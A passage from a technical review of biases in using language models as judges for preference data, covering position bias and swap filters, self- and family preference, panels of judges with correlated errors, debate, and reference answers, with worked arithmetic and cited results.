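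The doubling would be welcome if $\Delta$ measured only quality. But if the two answers are equally good and the whole 0.5 is a bonus for A's length, the longer answer wins 60% of the labels with random order and 73% after the filter. In the earlier example, where B was better by 0.4 but A got a 0.6 bonus for length, the filter raises the share of wrong labels from 55% to 60% if there is no position bias. Xu and colleagues found that a majority vote over both orders did not change length bias. Discarding the disagreements makes that bias more visible in the labels.

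The filter also doubles the quality gap, so a reward model that fitted the surviving pairs perfectly would rank answers exactly as before, with the gaps between them twice as wide. Real reward models don't fit perfectly, and length is probably easier to learn than correctness, so it matters how often the chosen answer is the longer one.

The effect of a filter that keeps only pairs with the same verdict in both orders depends partly on which pairs it keeps. Suppose the better answer in every pair has a quality advantage of 1, and the judge gives the longer answer a bonus of 1. In half the pairs the better answer is longer, so the judge's net preference for it is $\Delta = 2$. In the other half it is shorter and the two effects cancel, so $\Delta = 0$. With a position bias of $\kappa = 1$, the filter keeps 71% of the first half and 39% of the second. This raises the share of labels that choose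 the longer answer from 67% to 81%.

Accuracy on the surviving labels, checked against trusted anchors, also rises from 67% to 81%. But the filter has removed many of the pairs in which the shorter answer was better, so the longer answer is now better in 64% of pairs, up from half. The bias has shifted into the choice of pairs, and measuring position consistency or accuracy would not reveal it.

### If the verdicts are not independent

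The independence assumption is the weakest part of the calculation. At temperature zero, GPT-4o rarely changed its verdict when Wei and colleagues repeated a prompt. Most of the randomness in the calculation may therefore represent fixed quirks of each pair, such as a phrase that sways the judge, which would push both verdicts toward the same response.

If all the randomness is of this kind, the filter in the example with $\Delta = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 1$ keeps 56% of pairs instead of 42%, and A's share of them is 67% instead of 73%. The filter still sharpens the labels, but less. Position also no longer cancels exactly. A's share would be 62% with no position bias and 71% with $\kappa = 2$, so a more position-biased judge produces more one-sided labels. Real judges probably fall somewhere between the two cases.

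The assumption that coming first helps both answers equally can also fail. If a long answer gains more from coming first than a short one does, the difference stays in the filtered labels, and a reader couldn't tell it from a preference for length using only the pair's two verdicts.

Wang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that conflicting verdicts mark the less reliable labels. They calculated how mixed each question's verdicts were across orders and repeated samples, then had people judge the most mixed 20%. GPT-4's overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 73.8%. The human majority was also the answer key, so those 16 questions presumably counted as correct automatically. That leaves an accuracy of about 67% on the other 64 questions, a modest gain over 62.5%. Sending the conflicts to people cost $23.10, compared with $30 for labelling everything by hand. It also kept the difficult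 pairs in the data, whereas the swap filter discards them.

### Close pairs and lopsided pairs

The rate of conflicting verdicts depends heavily on how close the two answers are in quality. GPT-4's verdicts conflicted on 46.3% of questions when Wang and colleagues compared Vicuna-13B with ChatGPT, but on only 5.0% when they compared Vicuna-13B with the much weaker Alpaca-13B. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 82.5% and 52.5%. GPT-4's verdicts also conflicted often when the two scores were within a point of each other, and fairly rarely when they were three or more points apart.

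*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025; not the 2026 paper with the same main title) tested this on a larger scale, with 15 judges, 22 tasks, answers from about 40 models and over 150,000 evaluations. Position bias was greater than chance would produce and varied considerably between judges and tasks. It was strongly affected by the quality gap between the answers, but only weakly by the length of the prompt's components.

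A judge that gives the first answer a constant bonus contradicts itself less often when one answer is clearly better, so fewer contradictions are not evidence of weaker bias. With independent verdicts and $\kappa = 1$ throughout, the judge contradicts itself on 61% of pairs when the answers are equal, 29% when the gap is 2, and 5% when the gap is 4. The bias is equally strong in each case, but it changes fewer verdicts when the gap is larger.

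A judge's position consistency therefore means little unless we know which pairs it judged. A judge that is 95% consistent when comparing GPT-4 answers with Alpaca answers may be less consistent when comparing four samples from a single model, because such samples are probably closer in quality than answers from different models.

Position consistency also does not measure which position the judge favours when its verdicts conflict. Shi and colleagues measure that separately as *preference fairness*, according to *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024).

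### Has position bias faded?

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found strong position bias in every judge it tested, and most of them favoured the first answer. Judges have improved a great deal since then, so it would be reasonable to expect most of the bias to be gone.

Judging each pair in both orders has nearly removed position bias for some judges. *BayesJudge* tested three judges on pairs of summaries from SummEval, showing each pair in both orders at temperature zero. The table gives its bias estimates converted to $\kappa$, where a negative value means the judge favours the second answer. The counts cover pairs on which the judge's two verdicts differed.

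| Judge | $\kappa$ | Conflicting pairs | Chose first place both times | Chose second place both times | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.22 | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.14 | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4.70 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

These estimates imply that, ignoring ties, DeepSeek would pick the second of two equally good summaries about 55% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 76% and Claude Haiku 99%. The main experiment used 1,000 pairs. If all three judges saw the same set, Claude Haiku gave the same verdict in both orders on fewer than one pair in ten, so a swap filter would have discarded nearly all the pairs.

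*BayesJudge* describes DeepSeek as effectively free of position bias because the range of plausible values for its bias includes zero. But the raw counts split 68 to 38, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if the judge favored neither position. The bias is still small, and a builder who shuffled the answers could probably ignore it.

The prompt may partly explain Claude Haiku's extreme result. It asked for only a single letter, so the judge couldn't reason before answering. Wang and colleagues found that explaining first improved accuracy, and it might have helped here. The summaries could also have been unusually hard to tell apart, since 16 systems had summarised the same news articles. But the result doesn't seem to be a fluke of one dataset. *DIAL* collected verdicts from 21 judges in both orders. On answers from Chatbot Arena, Claude Haiku 4.5 was again among the five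 judges that contradicted themselves most, along with Mistral-Small 3.2, Qwen3-30B without reasoning, GLM4-9B and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B.

The estimated effects differed in both sign and size across *DIAL*'s judges. Position bias has therefore faded in some models but not others, and a model's release date is a poor guide to whether its bias has faded. Most of these judges are small or cheap, which makes them a fair sample of what builders use for labelling but leaves open how the strongest current models behave. Builders can cheaply measure a judge's position bias by testing a few hundred pairs in both orders.

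### Why identical answers are a poor test

The evidence may conflict because researchers use different kinds of pairs. If the two answers are identical, the judge can detect this and declare a tie. If they are close but worded differently, it has to choose on some basis, which may be their position.

A badly biased judge can get a perfect score on a position-bias test that shows it the same answer twice. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the judges always called a tie when both answers were the same, although all of them had strong position bias on other pairs.

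The *BayesJudge* prompt offered Claude Haiku a tie as a third option, but it still picked the summary shown second in both orders on 794 pairs. Allowing ties doesn't protect against position bias if the judge doesn't use them when the texts differ.

The summaries also differed in quality. Human raters called a tie in only 14.7% of their judgements on the 1,000 SummEval pairs. That figure probably understates how many pairs were close, because a rater's average scores had to match almost exactly to count as a tie. Even so, position probably decided some pairs in which one summary was noticeably better. In the model, a bonus of 4.7 would outweigh a very clear difference in quality.

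The two experiments used different judges and prompts, so they don't show exactly how different two answers must be before a judge stops calling a tie and starts choosing by position. A better test would give one judge pairs of identical, close and clearly unequal answers, using the same prompt and allowing ties.

### Estimating the order effect

Swapping treats each pair separately, but position bias belongs to the judge. *DIAL* estimates one order effect per judge from all its verdicts and subtracts it. In its model, the log-odds that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ are

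$$s_i - s_j + a\,b$$

where $s$ is the judge's score for each item, $b$ is its order effect (the $\kappa$ used above), and $a$ is $+1$ if item $i$ comes first and $-1$ if it comes second.

The builder doesn't have to swap any particular pair. Suppose the judge compares A with B, B with C, and C with A, and the first-named item comes first each time. Adding up the three log-odds gives

$$(s_A - s_B + b) + (s_B - s_C + b) + (s_C - s_A + b) = 3b$$

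The scores cancel, leaving the order effect. Judging each pair once could therefore be enough in principle, which for seven answers means 21 calls instead of 42. A single verdict per pair is far too noisy to give log-odds, so the estimate has to pool many prompts. It also assumes that one set of scores explains all the comparisons, an assumption that swapping doesn't require.

If a builder only compares a large model's answers with a small model's and always puts the large model's answer first, no amount of such data can separate the effect of order from the difference in quality. Swapping the order in even a small share of the pairs would fix this.

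*DIAL* tested the method on over 410,000 verdicts from three benchmarks. When it kept all the verdicts in one order but only 5% of those in the other, a ranking that didn't account for order became much worse at predicting human choices, while the corrected ranking predicted them about as well as before. Adding eight artificial judges that picked the first answer 90% of the time made the uncorrected ranking even worse but had little effect on the corrected one.

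These tests ranked models, but a builder labelling preference data needs a verdict on each pair of answers. If the judge provides probabilities, the builder could subtract the bias $b$ from its log-odds. The correction helps less with plain verdicts. If Claude Haiku chooses whichever summary is shown second in both orders, the builder can't tell which summary is better, even knowing Haiku's bias precisely.

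### Matching human preferences

A judge without position bias may still disagree with people, and *DIAL* treats this as a separate problem. It combines the corrected scores of several judges into one shared ranking, then uses a small number of human comparisons to decide how much weight to give that ranking.

Ranking 20 models from human labels alone means estimating 19 independent scores. If the judges have the order and relative spacing right, the human labels are needed only to estimate one number, the overall scale, and the expected error is 19 times smaller for the same number of labels. But if the judges are wrong, relying on them adds an error that more human labels can't remove. *DIAL* therefore also fits versions in which the human labels can change the ranking, and chooses between them by estimating how well each would predict a new human comparison.

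On Chatbot Arena, human labels alone sometimes gave no usable ranking when there were fewer than 800 comparisons. This can happen when a model loses every comparison in the sample, because its best-fitting score is then minus infinity. The combined method still produced rankings close to the held-out human ranking.

But the shared ranking did not fit every group of users. *DIAL* tested it separately on the 828 prompts that were not in English. With all the available human labels for those prompts, the test rejected the overall ranking in every usable split of the data. When the ranking came only from non-English prompts, the test rejected it in none of them. A correction that looks good on the whole dataset can therefore fit a minority of the data badly, even after position bias is gone.

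*BayesJudge* found a similar division between experts and crowdworkers on SummEval. Using only GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, corrected for position, it correctly predicted an expert's label 59.5% of the time and a crowdworker's 39.2%. Using only the other raters' labels, its accuracy was 43.7% for experts and 68.9% for crowdworkers, who outnumbered the experts five to three. Adding the judge's verdicts to the human labels raised accuracy to 65.3% for experts and lowered it to 42.3% for crowdworkers. Whether this is an improvement depends on whose preferences the dataset is meant to represent.

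## Does a panel of judges from different model families cancel self-preference?

Even after correcting for answer order, a judge's preferences may depend partly on which model wrote the answers. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) gave early evidence that models could recognise their own text and, as judges, tended to prefer it. Labelling preference pairs with GPT-4 therefore risks training other models to write like GPT-4. The obvious remedy is a panel of judges from several companies, whose votes can partly offset each other's favouritism. How well that works depends on what causes self-preference and on which models wrote the answers.

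### Recognition or familiarity

One proposed cause of self-preference is self-recognition, in which the judge detects that it wrote an answer and scores it higher. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) proposes instead that judges favour text they find predictable. A language model assigns a probability to every token it reads, and it assigns higher probabilities to its own writing than to text from other sources. A judge that gives predictable text higher scores will therefore favour its own answers even if it doesn't recognise them.

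If judges favour answers they recognise as their own, the bias should be limited to each judge's own model family, and a Claude judge would have no reason to share a GPT judge's preference for GPT answers. If they favour familiar text, any model whose writing they find predictable benefits, including one from another company that trained on similar data. Judges from three companies could then all favour the same answer because they find it predictable, whatever its quality. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges favour models that behave like them, which fits the familiarity explanation better.

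Style seems to account for much of the effect. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a third model rewrite both answers in each pair in the same "attractive" style. The self-preference of Llama-3.1-8B without chat training fell from 18.7 percentage points to 7.2. This drop is consistent with both explanations, though, because rewriting hides the author and also replaces phrasing familiar to the judge.

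### When the judge's own answer is better

A strong model should often pick its own answers, because they are often the best. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this on tasks with checkable answers and found that in some cases of apparent self-preference, the judge was right to prefer its own answer.

Most preference data has no answer key, so Chen and colleagues used outside judges as a substitute. Let $\delta$ be the quality gap between the judge's own answer and its rival's, and $b$ the bonus the judge gives itself. Their measure is the average of

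$$\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)$$

The first term is how often the judge picks its own output. The second is how often an unbiased judge would pick that output, estimated by combining the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, none of which came from the model families being tested.

In one comparison of 500 answer pairs, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time, while Llama picked Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time. Outside judges picked Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. Compared with the outside judges, Qwen slightly underrated its own answers and Llama favored its own, although the two models' results alone would suggest mild self-preference by Qwen. With 500 pairs, differences of two or three points could easily be chance. The outside judges are also imperfect, and agreed with human annotators on 74% of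 the 100 pairs checked.

Chen and colleagues also found that self-preference shrinks as models get larger, from 41.7 points for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. This alone doesn't show that large judges are fair.

But a judge that guessed at random would pick its own answers half the time. The smallest Qwen model presumably deserves to win far less often than that against the 70-billion-parameter Llama, so most of its 41.7 points could come from an inability to judge.

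Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, guard against this by first checking that a judge can pick the better of two clearly unequal answers at least 80% of the time. They then measure self-preference on pairs of nearly equal quality. They score each answer by averaging ratings from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and keep pairs whose scores differ by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. They take the rate at which the judge picks its own answers and subtract a baseline that leaves those answers out. Across 20 models, more capable judges were no less biased, and some were more biased.

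Their pairs are only roughly equal, however. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, over twice the permitted gap. With scores that noisy, a strong model's answer may well be better than a weak model's answer with the same score, so some of the strong judges' self-preference could still be good judgement.

### Four families judging one another

Family preference is easier to measure than self-preference, because several judges can score the same answer and only one of them is from the same family as the model that wrote it. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured it with open-weight models from four families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared the answers from all six pairs of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements. No judge scored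 its own answers. The researchers averaged the two verdicts on each pair, so an answer that won in one order and lost in the other got 0.5.

The natural way to look for bias is row-wise, by comparing a judge's average score for its own family with its average score for the other three. The column-wise alternative takes one family's answers and compares the related judge's score with the other judges' scores. The third column and the row-wise differences in the table can be calculated from the published scores because each judge's four averages must add up to 2.

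| Family | Score from its own judge | Its judge's average for other families | Other judges' average for it | Row-wise difference | Column-wise difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 | +0.160 | +0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.509 | +0.056 | +0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.459 | +0.057 | +0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 | −0.004 | +0.076 |

The Qwen and Yi judges have the same bias when each judge's scores for its own answers are compared with other judges' scores for those answers (column-wise). Comparing each judge's scores for its own answers with its scores for other models' answers (row-wise) makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look fair. But the row-wise difference has a 0.95 correlation with the panel's overall ratings, which were highest for Qwen's answers and lowest for Yi's.

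The algebra shows why. Write the average score that judge $j$ gives family $c$ as

$$P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

where $b_c$ is how well family $c$ does with the panel in general and $\gamma_{jc}$ is anything extra from judge $j$. The $b$ terms sum to zero, and so do the $\gamma$ terms in every row and every column. For family $f$, the row-wise difference then works out as $\tfrac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$, which mixes quality with bias. The column-wise difference is $\tfrac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$, because $b_f$ is the same for every judge and drops out.

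The column-wise lift averages 6.7 percentage points across the four families, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 8.4. It ranges from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

This correction can also go wrong, because an indecisive judge can appear to favour its own family. A Yi judge that called every pair a tie would give each family 0.5, and would appear to favour Yi by 0.079 because the other judges gave Yi only 0.421. Awuni and colleagues dropped a fifth family, Falcon, partly because its judge called ties 88.5% of the time, but the remaining judges also differ in how decisive they are. As a rough estimate, if the spread of a judge's scores is proportional to the share of pairs on which its two verdicts agreed, these differences alone would produce an average lift of about 0.010. That leaves most of the 0.067 unexplained.

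Differences in quality don't seem to explain the same-family effect either. On 248 pairs where two human annotators had agreed on a verdict, Awuni and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.382 in log-odds when they controlled for the human verdict and 0.370 when they didn't. The lift was also nearly the same, at 0.066, when they reran the smaller judges without the compression used in the main experiment.

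### How much familiarity explains

Awuni and colleagues also recorded the probability each judge assigned to the tokens in each answer. On average, tokens in same-family answers were about twice as probable as tokens in other answers. Controlling for this difference reduced the same-family effect by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

This supports the familiarity explanation without proving it. Coefficients in this kind of model can change for technical reasons when a researcher adds a variable, and an answer may be predictable to a judge because it is clear and correct. A proper test would vary how predictable the answers are while keeping their quality the same. The overall similarity of two models' styles, measured with a separate text-comparison model, did not predict the verdicts, but that measure would miss details such as the use of lists.

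All four families date from 2024. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) offers a hint of something similar in a newer model. Ten models graded Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to difficult questions, with the correct answer in the prompt. Of the mistakes Gemini 3.7 Flash made as a judge, 97% were accepting a wrong answer, compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 Terra. But Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote all the answers, so the Gemini judge may be just as lenient with other models' answers.

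### Position bias hides family preference

In the four-family experiment, judges picked a different winner on 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. Random error can't produce a rate that high. If a judge picks a given answer with probability $p$ in either order, its two verdicts conflict with probability $2p(1-p)$, which never exceeds 50%. The Gemma judge reversed itself on 78.8% of pairs, the rate expected from a judge that ignores the content and picks the first answer 88% of the time.

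Every reversed pair scores 0.5, so it adds nothing to the measured lift. On pairs where both verdicts agreed, the lift was 0.211, about three times the headline figure. Awuni and colleagues warn against treating this as the true size of the bias, because some judges, such as Qwen, contribute a disproportionate share of the stable pairs. The higher figure still matters to dataset builders because a swap filter keeps only the stable pairs. The earlier calculation showed that the filter can double any preference other than position, including family preference.

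Changing the judges changed many of the outcomes. Panels with one judge from the same family as the model that wrote one of the answers disagreed with a reference panel of all four families on 18.5% of comparisons. A Qwen judge alone disagreed with the reference on 22.1%, and a Gemma judge alone on 58.3%. Family preference explains only part of this disagreement, and Gemma's is probably due more to position bias.

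### What a three-family panel cancels

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues proposed the panel as a remedy in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). They replaced one large judge with several smaller ones from different families. Across six datasets, the panel agreed with people more closely than the single judge did, showed less self-preference and cost much less.

The measured lift gives an idea of how much self-preference such a panel would leave. Suppose judges from families A, B and C each add 0.067 to their own family's score, and the panel averages the three scores. When an answer from A meets one from B, judge A adds 0.067 on one side, judge B adds 0.067 on the other, and the two cancel. When an answer from A meets one from an outside family D, only judge A has a favourite. Its bonus survives, divided by three:

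$$\frac{0.067 + 0 + 0}{3} \approx 0.022$$

So the panel reduces the bias to a third but extends it to two more families. Answers from A, B and C all gain an unfair advantage over D's, not just A's as with a single judge from A. In a dataset such as UltraFeedback, whose answers come from 17 models, many of the models would have no judge from their own family on a three-family panel.

The 0.067 figure slightly overstates the bonus from one judge, because it compares that judge with others that favour their own families. Answers scored an average of 0.551 with their own family's judge, and would have scored 0.5 without family preference. The bonus relative to a neutral judge is therefore about 0.05, and the advantage that remains over an outsider is about 0.017.

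Self-preference also cancels between panel members only if their bonuses are equal, and the four families' bonuses differed. Gemma's was 0.084 and Llama's was 0.034, so a three-judge panel containing both would still favour Gemma over Llama by about 0.017, which is as large as the bias against a model from a family outside the panel.

Majority voting can leave more bias than averaging. With three judges, judge A's vote changes the result only when the other two disagree. If they disagree on half of the pairs in which both answers are equally good, half of judge A's self-preference bonus remains, or 0.034. If they disagree on only a quarter of such pairs, a quarter remains, or 0.017.

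A panel doesn't cancel a bias that all its judges share. Verbosity bias is mostly a problem of cheap judges, so a builder who switches from one frontier judge to three cheap ones may replace self-preference with a preference for long answers.

### How many votes a panel is worth

A panel is also supposed to reduce random error, since a mistake by one judge can be outvoted by the others. This works only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose each judge's error has variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two judges have correlation $\rho$. The average of $k$ judges then has variance

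$$\frac{s^2\,\big(1 + (k-1)\rho\big)}{k}$$

With $n$ independent judges the variance would be $s^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

$$n = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.8 independent votes. Adding more judges helps little, because the effective number of votes, $n$, cannot exceed $1/\rho$, which is 2 here.

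*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated across nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and a judge made an error when it disagreed with their majority. The average correlation was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, only slightly more than the 1.96 from five of them.

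All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent judges of the same accuracy would be expected to do that on fewer than one. Unanimous agreement was therefore weaker evidence than it would have been from independent judges, and the label was right 90.9% of the time when all nine agreed.

Some items are harder than others, which makes judges' errors coincide even if the judges have nothing else in common. To account for this, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement. The correlation fell to 0.060, so difficulty, at least as measured by human disagreement, explains little of the original correlation.

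Judging whether one sentence follows from another isn't much like choosing between two chat answers. But Kohli also tested the panel on RewardBench, a set of preference pairs. The panel was worth 2.0 votes there, which implies a correlation of about 0.44.

Kohli's panel was 72.0% accurate on the main task, barely above the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, at 71.8%. On a second set of sentence pairs, the panel scored 77.7%, well below the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 84.2%. These results are consistent with those of Verga and colleagues, who, according to Kohli, compared their panel with the average judge. Kohli's panel also beat the average of its nine judges on the main task, which was 67.5%.

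Which comparison matters depends on whether the builder has trusted anchors, because the best judge was a different model on each of those two datasets and finding it took labels. A builder who has anchors could pick one good judge and avoid paying for the other eight. Without them, a panel at least protects against picking a bad judge.

### Leaving out related judges

The simplest way to remove the remaining advantage over outsiders is to exclude any judge related to either answer. If A's answer is compared with D's, only B and C vote, and neither has an answer of its own to favour. Chen and colleagues chose their outside judges by this rule, and they also dropped DeepSeek-V3 from the panel when they used it to rewrite answers.

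Excluding a judge from the same model family as one of the answers loses less information than it seems to, because correlated judges add little. At a correlation of 0.391, three judges are equivalent to 1.68 independent votes and two are equivalent to 1.44. The loss is larger when the answers come from two different families on the panel, because a three-judge panel then has only one judge left.

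Excluding judges from pairs that contain an answer from their own model family also means that different judges label different parts of the dataset. If one judge has a strong bias toward long answers, answers from its own family never benefit from that bias, while answers from all other families do. A rule meant to remove family preference could therefore give families outside the panel a new advantage. Choosing judges with similar, small length biases would fix this, but rotating the judges on the remaining pairs would not.

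### Weighting the votes

Another approach is to keep all the judges but combine their votes differently. Kohli tried weighting judges by accuracy, and also tried the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each judge's pattern of errors. On the main task, the panel reached 72% accuracy, while independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have reached about 94%. Neither method closed more than 11% of this gap on any dataset, even with access to the correct answers.

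*CARE* models the correlations between judges directly. It allows for hidden confounders, such as length, that could bias several judges in the same direction, and so gives less weight to their agreement. Kohli reports that it reduced the error of the combined scores by up to 25%. This figure is not comparable with the 11%, because the 25% is a share of total error and the 11% is a share of the gap to an ideal panel.

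Xu and colleagues prove that verdicts alone can't separate a length bonus from quality. The proof also applies to panels, however the builder weights the votes. A panel can reveal that one judge likes length more than another, but not whether the second judge is neutral. The four-family experiment has the same limit. If all the judges liked a particular family's style, $b_c$ would include that shared preference, which would look like quality. Separating the preference from quality requires trusted anchors or an assumption about the judges.

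Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume in *UDA* that the judges' consensus is a good stand-in for the truth. Their method uses Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by their wins and losses. Each judge's verdicts produce a set of ratings for the answering models, and a small neural network adjusts how far each verdict moves those ratings, to make the judges' ratings agree. The spread between judges fell by up to 63.4%, and the average correlation with human judgements rose by 24.7%.

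This approach should work well against self-preference, because a judge that favours its own answers disagrees with the others. But it can't detect a preference for long answers that the judges share. If three judges favour long answers and a fourth does not, moving towards the consensus would make the fourth judge worse. The rise in correlation with human judgements suggests that such cases didn't dominate in those experiments. The method corrects ratings of models, so anyone building a preference dataset would still have to turn those ratings into labels for individual pairs.

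### Varying the model, the prompt or the scale

A panel can also get variety without using judges from different companies. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had several kinds of three-judge panel rate how positive and how toxic sentences were, and measured how far each panel's average rating was from the average human rating.

| What differs within the group | Reduction in bias, sentiment | Reduction in bias, toxicity |
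|---|---|---|
| Model, with prompt and scale free to vary | 37.0% | 34.6% |
| Model only | 27.9% | 18.6% |
| Scale only | not listed here | 25.2% |

The last figure is misleading because one scale, from −3 to 3, made judges rate sentences as far too toxic, and averaging it with the others diluted that error. Without that scale, the reduction was 4.6%. Varying only the amount of detail in the prompt also did less than varying the model. The first additional judge brought the largest gain, and judges beyond the third added little, much as the formula for correlated votes predicts.

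Mixing models worked because some models rated too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancelled. Other biases that point in different directions, such as self-preference, might partly cancel in the same way. But the experiment only used ratings of single sentences and didn't test preference pairs or self-preference.

### Letting the judges argue

In a debate, judges read one another's reasoning before the final verdict. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one model judge a pair of answers. A second model, encouraged to disagree, criticised the judgement, and the first model then kept or revised its verdict. The researchers repeated the procedure with the answers in the other order, or with one answer padded, and counted how often the final verdict stayed the same.

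Debate made the verdicts less stable. When a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 was both judge and critic, position consistency on one dataset fell from 77.2% to 69.6% after one round. It fell to 59.4% when DeepSeek-V3 was the critic. Consistency after padding also fell, from 73.6% to 65.4%, when the R1 model was its own critic. Further rounds made little difference.

Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but their measure counts every changed verdict, and a longer exchange gives random variation more chances to change one. A critic told to disagree would probably make verdicts less stable even if neither model were biased. Repeating the debate on an unchanged prompt would show how much of the drop in stability is noise. Whether the cause is bias or noise, debate costs more and produces less reliable labels.

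They had better results with a "meta-judge", a model that reads several independent judgements and then decides. Bias stayed at about the level of a single judge when the meta-judge had to choose one of the existing judgements, and was lower when it wrote a new one. They did not test self-preference, and a meta-judge also belongs to a model family. If it favours reasoning that resembles its own, panel judges from the same family would get extra influence.

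### When the judge's relatives wrote the training data

Choosing judges from different families assumes that a model's name shows which judges it resembles. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where it doesn't. Developers often train a model, called the student, on answers written by a stronger model. If the stronger model or a related one later serves as the judge, it may favour the student for having learned its style, even if the student comes from a different company and has a different architecture.

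Familiarity would easily explain this, since a student trained on a model's answers learns to write text to which that model assigns high probability. The LLM-jp-4 pipeline likewise used gpt-oss-120b as both teacher and judge.

A panel helps if only one of its members was the student's teacher. The earlier arithmetic then applies, with the student counted as an extra member of the teacher's family. But many models are trained on a mixture of sources. If a student was trained on answers from GPT, Claude and Gemini, a panel of those three judges could unanimously favour it over a model trained on human writing, and excluding related judges would remove the whole panel.

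Chen and colleagues found that training two kinds of model on the same data reduced self-preference in both. This may be because their answers became more alike, leaving each judge with less of its own style to favor. Neither necessarily became fairer to a third model. If both learned to favor the style of the shared data, a panel of the two would count that preference twice.

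## Does a reference answer make the judge fairer?

Judges from different companies can share a preference, and voting among them doesn't remove it. A reference answer gives them something outside their own preferences to compare the candidates with. The builder adds the reference to the judge's prompt, says it is a good answer, and asks which of the two candidates is better in light of it. The reference can be written by a person, by a stronger model, or by the judge itself before it sees the candidates.

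Builders also differ in what they ask the judge to do with the reference. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), judges only check facts. Several judges each read a question, one answer and a reference, then reply "True" or "False" with an explanation, and a vote combines their replies. Other builders ask the judge to pick whichever candidate is more similar to the reference.

Length and formatting have little effect on a true-or-false check, but the check leaves many pairs unlabeled. If each answer is right 60% of the time, independently of the other, only 48% of pairs contain one right and one wrong answer. In the rest, both answers get the same verdict, so the builder has to drop the pair or find another reason to choose.

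### Grading mathematics

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reports the best-known early result. GPT-4 compared two small models' answers to ten mathematics questions, in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 cases. That fell to 6 when it reasoned step by step first, and to 3 when it solved each problem separately and then saw its own solution as a reference.

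MT-Bench, the set of test conversations from the same paper, comes with reference answers written by GPT-4. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, checked the 40 references for mathematics and reasoning and found 15 of them wrong or inconsistent. One question asked for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 made a sign error, got zero instead of 3, and said that the three points lie on a line.

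A reference like this mostly causes the judge to reject correct answers, so counting accepted wrong answers would miss most of the damage. The judge will still reject a candidate that wrongly gives the area as 5, because 5 disagrees with the reference, but it will also reject one that correctly answers 3.

### Human references

Krumdick and colleagues corrected the faulty references by hand. They also worked with experts to write 160 questions about business and finance, each with a reference that they verified at least twice. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three annotators marked each answer as correct or incorrect. The judges then marked the same answers with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with the human-written reference. The table gives their agreement with the annotators, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly.

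| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi 4 | right | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi 4 | wrong | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |

Scores this low must be corrected for chance, since a judge that guessed would agree with the annotators far more than 7% of the time. Without a reference, all three judges did much worse on questions they had answered incorrectly than on those they had answered correctly. The human reference closed most of that gap, and all of it for GPT-4o.

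The judges' own references made much less difference. In pairwise judging, Krumdick and colleagues found that these references helped only on questions the judge could answer. The single-answer scores above don't clearly show this pattern. Llama's agreement fell on the questions it had answered correctly and rose on the others, but the margins of error are too wide for either change to mean much.

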